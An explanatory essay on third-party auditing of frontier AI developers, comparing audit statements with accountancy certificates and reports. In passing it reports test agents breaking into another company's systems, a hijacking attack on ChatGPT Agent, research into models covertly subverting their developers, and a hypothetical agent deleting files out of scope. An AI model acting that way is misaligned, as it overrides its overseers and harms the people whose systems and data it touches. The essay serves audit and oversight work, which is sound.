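# Fact and Expert Opinion in Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Systems

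## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer checks

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body with access to non-public information checks the developer's safety claims and practices. Financial audits work in a similar way. An outside accountant checks a company's published accounts against its books, and investors who never see the books rely on the accountant's conclusion. An AI developer's claims concern how its system behaves and what precautions are in place. An auditor can check some of these claims as fact, such as which model the testers used and what it did in the test. Others are estimates or judgements, such as how often the model will misbehave once customers have it, or whether the safeguards are good enough.

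Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of general capability benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A system can therefore drop out of the category without changing. The paper defines a frontier developer as one that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends them, for example by further training or by adding the ability to use tools. A company that only builds products on another firm's model falls outside this definition.

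### Verifying claims and assessing practices

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They use "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. People who test models usually use the word more narrowly, for a test in which they give an AI system tasks or scenarios, then record and score its behaviour. Such a test can supply evidence for either auditing task.

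Before starting either task, an auditor needs criteria, the stated benchmarks for judging a claim or practice. Brundage and colleagues name three sources for them: the developer's own safety and security policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. An auditor who judges a developer against its own policy may find full compliance even though the policy is weak, and a reader who sees only the word "compliant" cannot tell how strong the policy is.

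The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge socially, such as addiction to AI. They would also cover computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, because a model can do damage inside the company without being released to the public.

An audit requires access to non-public information, whereas most outside testing relies on public documents and publicly available products. Such material rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, as Brundage and colleagues point out, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of this information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company, which develops the Claude models,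 therefore lets outside evaluators see what it will not publish and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

This definition describes an aim more than an existing practice. Brundage and colleagues call their vision deliberately ambitious. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit supports, and they place the best current work at the lowest level. Some of them have a stake in the subject. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits, and several co-authors work at organisations that examine frontier models.

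### The developer, the auditor and the people who rely on the result

An audit involves three parties. The auditee is the developer whose claims or practices are under examination. The auditor examines them against the criteria and signs a statement. The relying party is anyone who acts on that statement, whether a regulator, customer, insurer, investor or member of the public.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe arising from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of that argument in the spring of 2026. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version of Anthropic's report, and undertook to publish again if the final text materially affected its "opinions" (METR, 2026). The word "opinions" is accurate because METR was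 judging whether an argument about a future catastrophe held up, which could not be settled by checking log files.

The parties that rely on an audit want different things from it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a business or government agency without AI expertise can use an audit in place of tests it could not run itself. An insurer can use one to price a risk it would otherwise exclude, and Brundage expects insurers to be among the first to insist on audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer needs to know how often failures occur, whereas a customer may only want to know that the product it is buying is the one the auditor examined.

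### Repeating a test, reviewing it and trying harder

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party work. In confirmation, the third party examines the developer's work by re-running its tests, reviewing whether they measure what the developer says they measure, or tracing the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. In robustness work, the third party tests the same safety claim with its own methods. In supplementation, it lends the developer expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field, without checking a claim itself.

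The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat a test by following its documented procedure sometimes discover errors in the original test, or find that small changes to the wording of the instructions change the model's behaviour. Exact repetition may also be impossible, because frontier models do not always respond in the same way to the same input.

Audit results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do or tends to do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Tests of safeguards have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's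 team at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. After further analysis, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first attempt, it could have truthfully reported that it had found no usable attack, and the report would have misled readers about the product's security.

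### Who does the work

Nonprofits, specialist companies, large commercial firms and government institutes all examine frontier models. METR and Apollo Research come up most often. Apollo focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Two government institutes, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements.

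Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally. METR reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

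Pressure for closer inspection grew after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated and spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access like an employee's.

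Anthropic began with a commercial firm, Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will have the leading role, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

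From October, six staff members of METR, an outside evaluator, had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, says Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a later risk report. It has narrower access than METR and needs approval to publish.

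OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and a second assessment would test the monitoring of models.
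- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment, that OpenAI may request redactions, and that it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its task is closer to supplementation than to an audit.

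*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models without embedding outsiders in the company.

### How far the developers act by choice

These arrangements remained largely voluntary in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's programme because nobody was forcing the company to do anything, but insisted that it fell short of the promise made in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* pointed to political pressure, since OpenAI itself linked the assessments to the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that several developers had signed that autumn. The two readings are compatible, because a company can feel strong pressure to admit an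 auditor and still be free to set the terms.

Most of the criticism concerns the terms of access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance. Standards are indeed lacking, and Anthropic had said much the same in September. Their absence also leaves the auditee with considerable control over what the auditor sees, so anyone relying on an audit needs to know the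 terms of access as well as the findings.

### One assurance, four claims

A constructed example helps to separate the kinds of statement that an audit may contain. Suppose that a developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by operating software for its user. The developer says that the agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the systems, files and actions that the customer has permitted. Behind that assurance there may be any of four claims:

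- Claim A: in 1,000 logged runs of a named build, no out-of-scope action was recorded.
- Claim B: on tasks like those tested, the rate of out-of-scope actions is below 0.3%.
- Claim C: the rate in real use is below 0.3%.
- Claim D: the safeguards are adequate.

Claim A is a record, so an auditor can settle it by going through the logs, confirming that they come from the named build, and applying an agreed definition of an out-of-scope action. Claim B is an estimate because it extends the result to runs that nobody has carried out. A thousand clean runs do not prove that the rate is zero. If the runs are independent, an agent that goes out of scope in one run in a thousand on average will still produce a thousand clean runs about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Claim C is an estimate too, and it also assumes that customers' tasks and permissions resemble those of the test, which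 the logs cannot establish. Claim D is a judgement about how much protection is enough, and two competent auditors with the same logs and estimates could disagree about it. All four claims could be merged in a press release into "independently verified as safe", even if the auditor had confirmed only Claim A. An insurer might then take the phrase to mean Claim C, and a regulator might take it to mean Claim D.

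Real assessments also mix fact with expert opinion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and OpenAI's description of the Apollo pilot, which Mowshowitz reproduces, lists four such claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is a claim about past events, but an auditor can search only the activity that OpenAI logged, and finding nothing is weak evidence if the monitoring would have missed an attempt. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which is an inference about cases that may never have occurred. A third, that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion, requires someone to judge which evaluations are strong enough.

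## Certificates and reports: what each one says

After going through the agent's 1,000 logged runs, an auditor must write a document, in which they may confirm a record, give an opinion, or do both. Indian accountancy teaching distinguishes certificates from reports. A certificate, in the strict sense, is a signed confirmation that stated facts are accurate, and it contains no estimate or opinion. A report is a signed account of an examination, including the auditor's opinion and its basis. Working accountants use the two words much more loosely, and a document headed "certificate" often contains an opinion.

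### The distinction in Indian accountancy teaching

The Institute of Cost Accountants of India's *Provision Relating to Audit Under Companies Act*, a study note for the institute's 2020 examinations, defines an audit certificate as "a written confirmation of the accuracy of the information stated therein". It says a certificate involves no opinion, whereas an audit report contains the auditor's opinion on the accounts. The note lists twelve differences between the two. A certificate rests on particular data that can be checked for accuracy and covers only part of the accounts, while a report covers the whole year's transactions and may suggest improvements. The note describes the certificate as objective and the report as subjective. It also claims that a certificate guarantees the "absolute correctness" of its figures, and therefore places a heavier responsibility on the person who signs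 one.

Teaching texts from universities and colleges exclude estimates as well as opinions from certificates. According to CSJMU's *Auditor report and certificate* (2022), course material from an Indian university, a certificate does not include "any estimate or opinion", and THK Jain College's *Audit Report & Certificate* has nearly the same wording. Claim B (that the agent's failure rate on similar tasks is below 0.3%) is an estimate, so this definition excludes it from a certificate even if everyone accepts the arithmetic. The word "estimate" matters here because the figure may not look like anyone's opinion, since two statisticians who apply the same formula to the same 1,000 runs will calculate the same upper limit on the failure rate.

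Accountants usually associate the distinction between certificates and reports with the *Guidance Note on Audit Reports and Certificates for Special Purposes*, which the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI) issued in March 1984. ICAI issued the note because companies were increasingly asking its members to sign statements outside the ordinary annual audit. The note covered the scope and contents of both documents and who was responsible for preparing the figures.

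A report has more parts than a certificate. The Institute of Cost Accountants of India requires the auditor to identify the accounts under examination, and to make clear that the company's management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor only for the opinion. A further paragraph describes the scope of the work, including the fact that the auditor tested a sample of the evidence. Then comes the opinion on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view". It can take four forms:

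- An unqualified opinion means that the auditor has no significant reservations.
- A qualified opinion means that the accounts give a true and fair view apart from specific matters, which the auditor describes.
- An adverse opinion means that they do not give a true and fair view.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion.

A strict certificate does not allow such gradations. One of the institute's specimens covers a return that a company files with the Reserve Bank of India about the deposits it holds. The accountant certifies that the figures for deposits and interest rates are correct, as shown by the records examined. If a figure doesn't match the records, the accountant cannot sign until the company corrects it.

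### How American certificates became opinions

In the United States in the 1930s, "certificate" was the usual name for the document that an independent accountant attached to a company's financial statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, had rules on what it had to contain. In *Accountants' Certificates* (1937), Carman Blough, the SEC's chief accountant, told practising accountants in Boston and Philadelphia how those rules had changed.

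The SEC's original rule required accountants to state that they had made a reasonable investigation, and that they had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the company's statements were true and left out no material fact. This came close to vouching for the truth of the accounts, although accountants were still stating a belief. In January 1934 the American Institute of Accountants published its correspondence with the New York Stock Exchange, which included suggested wording titled "accountants' report". The SEC later replaced its original rule with one that resembled the Institute's form. The new rule required accountants to describe the scope of their audit and state their opinion of the financial statements and of the company's accounting principles and procedures.

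The new rule let readers see what the accountant had examined, which helped them judge how far to rely on the accountant's belief in the accounts. Without that information, they would have to trust the accountant. But the SEC still called the document a certificate. Blough defined it as the accountant's "expression of opinion" on the company's policies, statements and footnotes. Indian textbooks exclude almost exactly this from their definition of a certificate.

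Much of Blough's address concerned wording. After several paragraphs of comment on the accounts, many accountants introduced their conclusion with "subject to the foregoing". When Blough asked what they meant, some said they were objecting to the company's practice and others said they were only explaining it. Investors could not tell which they meant. The Indian study note resolves this ambiguity by making "subject to" the mark of a qualified opinion, but the convention helps only readers who know it.

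Blough also held that the financial statements and their footnotes belonged to the company, and the certificate to the accountant. He concluded that explanations should go in the footnotes and objections in the certificate, since a company cannot take exception to its own accounts. He admitted that the accountant often drew up the financial statements too. AI developers create a similar problem when they summarise an outside evaluator's findings in their own publications, because a reader may not be able to tell which sentences the evaluator would endorse.

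Some accountants tried to limit their responsibility by stating that they had not searched public records for mortgages on the company's property. Blough disliked this because an unusual disclaimer made readers suspect that the accountant had noticed something. He wanted the accountant to add that the audit had found nothing to indicate that the books were wrong, and he took an accountant's silence about depreciation to mean much the same thing. Accountants now use similar wording for what they call limited assurance, reporting that they found no sign of error.

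He was equally wary of criteria that only insiders shared. Some accountants certified that a company had followed principles accepted "in the public-utility industry". The SEC asked them to explain how these principles differed from those other businesses followed, and whether the difference was proper. An auditor who finds that an AI developer has complied with its own safety policy owes readers the same explanation.

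### India gives up absolute assurance

ICAI replaced its 1984 note with ICAI's *Guidance Note on Reports or Certificates for Special Purposes* (2016). The new note starts from a practical problem. Laws and contracts often prescribe the exact words that an accountant must sign, and those words often include "certify" or "true and correct". ICAI takes such language to indicate absolute assurance, meaning that the practitioner (the accountant who does the work) has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to zero. It does not expect practitioners to achieve this, and it attributes the limits of their work to eight causes:

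- the nature of financial reporting
- the testing of a selection of items instead of all of them
- the inherent limits of a company's internal controls
- evidence that is often persuasive without being conclusive
- the nature of the procedures that a particular situation calls for
- the practitioner's use of judgement in gathering evidence, weighing it and drawing conclusions
- in some cases, the characteristics of the subject matter when someone measures it against the criteria
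- the need to finish in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.

These causes affect some claims more than others. For Claim A, an auditor who reads all 1,000 of the AI agent's logs has no sampling problem. The limits of internal controls still matter, because the developer's own software produced the logs and may have failed to record something. Nearly all eight causes apply to Claim C, which is about the agent's failure rate in real use.

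The list is a good argument against guarantees but a weaker one against distinguishing certificates from reports, because being unsure of a fact is different from holding an opinion. An accountant may be slightly unsure whether a payment reached a bank account, since someone could have forged the bank statement, but this is still a question of fact that better evidence would settle. More evidence of the same sort would not settle a judgement such as Claim D, about whether safeguards are adequate.

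Besides dropping the guarantee, ICAI published a note in 2016 that associates the word "certificate" in a law or contract with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The practitioner may give only limited assurance if the circumstances permit no more. The note uses both "report" and "certificate" to mean an assurance report.

Some authorities still insist on the old wording. ICAI tells practitioners to consider whether readers might misunderstand the prescribed text, and to agree with the client on a version that adds the essential elements of an assurance report. If the authority rejects that version, the practitioner keeps evidence of the rejection and may then sign the prescribed form. The practitioner can enclose a separate statement that contains the missing elements and mentions the rejection. If the regulator has already ruled out any changes and there is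 no time for this exchange, the practitioner may sign the form at once and enclose the statement. A relying party may thus hold a one-sentence certificate that has to be read with the enclosed statement to be understood correctly. If somebody passes on the form alone, the next reader sees a guarantee that the practitioner did not intend to give.

The terms "certificate" and "report" are still used inconsistently. Before a public offering, Indian securities regulations require a certificate from the auditor that the company's promoters (its founders or controlling shareholders) have paid their share of the money. The certificate must be accompanied by the promoters' names and addresses and the amounts credited to the company's bank account. All of this is close to plain fact, yet the model document in ICAI's *Guidance Note on Reports in Company Prospectuses* (2019) is titled "Independent Auditor's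 Report". According to the same note, Indian company law treats the accountant as an expert whether the prospectus contains a report or a certificate.

Six years later, ICAI's model documents again had "certificate" in their titles. ICAI's *Handbook on Certificates by Chartered Accountants* (2025) defines a certificate as a document that affirms the truth of "a specific fact, condition, or status". Its preface, however, describes issuing a certificate as giving "a professional opinion", and the handbook tells members to follow the 2016 note. The handbook is a practical guide for accountants whose clients need a document to show to a bank or a government purchaser, which still ask for certificates.

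### Assurance, and findings without assurance

The 2016 note uses ISAE 3000 as its model, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence about a subject, assesses the subject against criteria and states a conclusion that should make readers more confident. The two levels of assurance differ in how much risk of error remains and in how the practitioner words the conclusion.

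For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. According to ICAI's 2025 handbook, the practitioner studies the subject matter, assesses where material errors could occur, and chooses tests that address those risks. They may inspect documents, observe work, repeat calculations and procedures, and seek confirmation from independent sources. The conclusion takes a positive form, for example that "in our opinion" the company has complied with a given law in all material respects.

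For limited assurance, the practitioner deliberately does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The practitioner words the conclusion negatively, reporting that "nothing has come to our attention" that suggests the company has not complied. A practitioner who notices something suspicious must investigate it. Even so, the value of finding nothing depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked, as CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent showed.

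Several rules in ICAI's 2016 note prevent practitioners from using limited assurance as a convenience. An error counts as material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the people who rely on the statement, and this threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. A practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. But one document can contain conclusions on separate matters at different levels of assurance. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance that an AI developer followed its procedure for approving a model's release, and limited assurance that its incident register is complete.

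The practitioner also needs suitable criteria before accepting the work. ICAI requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to the people who will use the result. Claim D, that the safeguards are adequate, does not meet this requirement because it includes no benchmark for "adequate". A practitioner could give assurance on it only after someone had written down what adequate safeguards must achieve.

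Accountants also do work that gives no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out checks the parties agreed on in advance and reports the result of each. The practitioner expresses no conclusion, so readers have to draw their own from the results. ICAI's handbook gives the example of comparing a list of major customers with the balances in the company's ledger.

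These findings are the nearest modern equivalent of what a strict certificate contains, but without the guarantee. For the AI agent, the parties might agree that the auditor will search all 1,000 logs for connections to systems outside the customer's permitted list. If the auditor finds none, the auditor reports only that result, and does not promise that the search was a good way to detect out-of-scope behaviour. The finding would still be accurate if the agent had deleted the wrong files on a permitted system.

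### What the documents in use today contain

Technology companies often show their customers two other types of document. A SOC 2 report covers the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud host. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security and, where the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. Independent certification bodies audit organisations against the standard and issue certificates to those that conform.

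| Document | What the practitioner does | What the practitioner signs | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures report (ISRS 4400) | Performs a list of checks that the parties agreed in advance | A description of each check and its result, with no conclusion | Each check gave the reported result. The reader must decide whether the checks were the right ones |
| Limited assurance report (ISAE 3000) | Makes deliberately restricted enquiries and tests, and pursues anything suspicious | A conclusion that nothing found suggests a material error | The practitioner looked and found no material error, but could have missed one |
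| Reasonable assurance report (ISAE 3000) | Assesses where material errors could lie and tests accordingly | A positive opinion, with qualifications if necessary | In the practitioner's opinion, the subject matter meets the named criteria. A material error is unlikely but possible |
| SOC 2 report | Examines a service provider's description of its system and its controls, on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | An opinion with reasonable assurance. A Type 2 report also lists the tests and their results | The controls had a suitable design and, in a Type 2 report, worked during the period. Later performance is uncertain |
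| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Audits a sample of the organisation's AI management processes against the standard | A certificate that names the organisation, the standard, the scope and the period of validity | The certification body judged that the management system conformed. The certificate does not establish how any model behaves |

Companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", although the SOC 2 document is a report containing an opinion, which may be qualified, rather than a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records a decision that the organisation's management system conforms to the standard. Auditors reach that decision partly by judging whether the organisation's way of assessing risk suits its circumstances, although the certificate is only a page or so of names and dates and looks like a plain record.

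Auditors also have to judge how serious a failure is. Certification auditors classify failures to meet a requirement as major or minor, and an organisation with minor ones can still receive its certificate if the certification body accepts its plan to correct them. ICAI's 2016 note describes the same difficulty in the case of a company that complies with nine provisions of a law and breaches a tenth. The practitioner has to decide whether the company complied with the law as a whole, which depends on how important the tenth provision is and how it relates to the others. A strict certificate could record nine provisions met and one breached, but calling the company "compliant" means giving an opinion on how much the breach matters.

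A customer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the agent's developer therefore learns something about how the developer organises its work, but nothing about Claims A, B or C. The certificate may not even cover the department or product line that built the agent, since an organisation can seek certification for just one of them.

### Who does the measuring

Assurance engagements also differ in who measures the subject matter. In an assertion-based engagement, someone other than the practitioner, usually the company, measures or evaluates it against the criteria, and the practitioner examines the outcome. For example, the agent's developer might run the 1,000 tests and the auditor check its count. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring, as when the auditor designs and runs the tests. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk resembles an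 assertion-based engagement, and Apollo's search for subversion inside OpenAI is closer to a direct one.

An auditor who starts from the developer's result may accept the developer's choice of tasks and definition of failure without much thought. Auditors can avoid this influence by taking the measurement themselves, but then nobody has independently checked their work. The accounting standards permit both approaches, so readers need to know which one the auditor used.

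The difference also affects what an opinion is about. ICAI's handbook lets the practitioner say either that the company has complied with a law or that the company's statement about its compliance is fairly stated. The second wording can mislead when the company admits a failure. Suppose the agent's developer publishes an accurate statement that its agent broke the permission policy in 20 of 1,000 runs. An auditor could truthfully conclude that this statement is fairly stated, and a hurried reader might take the clean opinion to mean that the agent had passed.

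Under ICAI's rules, when a company has properly described its own failure, the practitioner should normally give a qualified or adverse opinion about the underlying facts. If the engagement terms require an opinion on the company's statement, the practitioner may give an unqualified opinion but must add a paragraph drawing attention to the failure. AI evaluators who do not work under accounting standards have no such obligation unless their contracts create one.

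### Whether any certificate avoids judgement

The certificates that Indian accountants sign vary widely in how much judgement they contain. The return of deposits needs little, since the accountant compares figures with records. A certificate of a company's turnover involves more judgement than it appears to, because someone has to decide when a sale counts as complete. A net worth certificate depends on how the company's assets are valued. ICAI's handbook includes a model for certifying net worth for a visa application when nobody has kept books of account.

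The Reserve Bank of India requires an accountant's certificate about a finance company's ability to repay its depositors. The prescribed text, reproduced in a study note from the Institute of Cost Accountants of India, begins with "We certify" and continues with "I am of the opinion". The opinion is that the company can meet its liabilities, assuming it stays in business. Yet a few lines later, the study note repeats that an audit certificate involves no opinion. Its instructions for drafting certificates are more realistic, since they direct the accountant to disclose any fundamental assumptions and any reliance on a technical expert, and to present an interpretation of the law as only the accountant's own opinion.

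The 2025 handbook lists projected financial statements among the certificates that banks ask for when they lend to a project. The projected events have not happened, so an accountant has no record to check the figures against. The accountant could confirm that the company added up its projections correctly and used the growth rate it disclosed, but could only give an opinion on whether that rate is plausible.

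A strict certificate is still possible despite these examples, because the work behind a statement can require judgement without the statement itself containing any. The work always requires some. Even the accountant with the deposit figures has to decide whether the records look genuine and whether the company's explanations are credible. The statement that the accountant signs is still factual, in the sense used here, if competent people with the same records and definitions would have to agree on whether it is true.

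By this test, a single certificate can contain both fact and opinion. The securities regulation about promoters requires the auditor to certify that their contribution has arrived "in accordance with" the regulations. The names, the amounts and the credits to the bank account are facts. Whether the payments satisfy the regulations is a legal conclusion, which may be obvious in most cases but open to dispute in a few. An auditor who wanted a strict certificate would use it to confirm the payments and put the legal conclusion in a report.

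Claim A needs similar treatment, because "out of scope" can be as contestable as a legal rule. Suppose a customer asks the agent to tidy a folder and it deletes an old contract there. The customer had given it permission to delete files, so one reviewer may record nothing unusual while another records an out-of-scope action. The parties can prevent this disagreement by agreeing beforehand that an action is out of scope only if it involves a system, file or command that is not on a written list. They then make the judgement when they draw up the list, and the auditor only applies the list. The auditor should print that definition in the certificate. Without it, a customer who reads that the agent "stayed within its authorised scope" will probably assume that it did nothing the customer would have objected to.

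## What an auditor can state as fact

With a written list of permitted systems, files and commands, an auditor can look up whether an action was out of scope instead of judging it. Other statements about an AI system can go into a strict certificate too, if they meet four conditions:

- The statement concerns the past or the present.
- The parties fixed the meaning of its terms before anyone knew the results.
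- The auditor observed the fact or recomputed it.
- A second competent auditor with the same evidence would reach the same answer.

Accountants who report findings without a conclusion already follow similar rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) defines findings as factual results "capable of being objectively verified". It excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations, and requires terms that are clear and not open to varying interpretations.

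### Why each condition is necessary

An auditor cannot certify a forecast, because nobody can check today whether an agent will stay within its scope tomorrow. Nor, for the same reason, can they certify Claim B, the estimated failure rate on similar tasks. But an auditor could certify that a named formula, applied to 1,000 runs without a failure, gives an upper limit of 0.3% on that rate, because someone has already done that calculation.

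The timing of a definition matters as much as its precision. Suppose the agent deleted files without permission in two of the 1,000 runs, and the developer then redefined "out of scope" to cover only actions outside the customer's network. The count would fall to zero, and any auditor who applied the new definition would confirm it, even though the developer had chosen that definition to get that result. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, metrics and success criteria before they see results.

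A strict rule of this kind could keep unexpected findings out of the report, since a tester may find harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to define. The auditor should still report that behaviour as a separate finding, with the date the parties defined it. The IAASB's standard allows procedures to change during an engagement if the parties agree on amended terms.

An auditor who reports something without having observed or recomputed it is only repeating the developer's claim. At AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, auditors take formal statements by company staff largely at face value. They can still certify that someone made a statement, as in "The head of security told us on 4 November that nobody else had access to the model." The auditor should keep the attribution so that readers do not mistake the statement for a finding about access.

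The condition about a second auditor also comes from accounting. Under the IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018), practitioners who perform the same procedures "are expected to arrive at the same results". With AI models, however, repeating a test can change the result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested one compressed language model on three computer set-ups, using 500 questions from a general knowledge test. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the differences to randomness in how the model selects words. The second auditor should therefore start from the saved outputs of the original run, which will give the same score every time.

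Agreement between auditors does not make a finding accurate. If the developer has deleted three entries from a log, two auditors who count the entries will get the same wrong total.

### Six kinds of factual claim

The table applies these conditions to the factual claims that AI developers most often make. The right-hand column shows what remains uncertain when the developer ran the test on its own computers and the auditor came in afterwards.

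| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor takes on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system was a particular build | The model file, the system prompt, the list of tools and the settings | The computers that ran the test loaded these files and settings |
| A particular test ran on certain dates | Time-stamped logs, job records and bills for computing time | The clocks were right and nobody altered the records |
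| A defined outcome occurred a certain number of times in the logged runs | Every log, the written definition and the auditor's own count | The logging software recorded every action |
| The model achieved a certain score | The saved outputs, the answer key and the scoring program | The named model produced these outputs and nobody edited them |
| A policy, approval or control existed on a date | The document's version history, the signed approval or a copy of the control's settings | Nobody backdated the record |
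| Staff followed a listed procedure | A record of each step and interviews with the people who took it | Steps that left no record happened as staff describe them |

The auditor can identify a model by computing a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file. Changing any of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, will in practice change the hash, so two parties can confirm that they hold the same model by comparing hashes.

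A hash of the weights covers only part of the product. Brundage and colleagues list other parts that can change while the weights stay the same, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools, the memory, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. A certificate of identity has to cover these parts as well.

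Testing the product from outside cannot replace this evidence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, cannot verify that customers are using the expected version of a model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. An auditor could certify that the signatures matched within a stated tolerance, but could only infer that the models are identical.

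An auditor who re-runs a test also produces a new result, which doesn't directly confirm the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors may have to use a near-identical version of the model. If the developer reported 81% and the auditor's run gives 79%, the auditor can certify both figures. Whether the second confirms the first depends on how large a difference the parties agreed to accept.

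An auditor needs to word findings about policies and procedures carefully because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for AAL-2, including that the company followed its "release gate", the conditions that a model must meet before release. An auditor can certify that staff ran 12 named tests and an executive signed the results, if those are the gate's requirements. But if the gate requires the safety team to find the remaining risk acceptable, the auditor can certify only that the team recorded this view.

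### Cryptographic attestation

Many entries in the table's right-hand column are there because the developer's own computers ran the test and kept the logs. Cryptographic attestation can reduce the auditor's reliance on the developer. Here "attestation" means a computer chip's digital signature showing what software ran on the chip, whereas an accountant's attestation is a person's statement.

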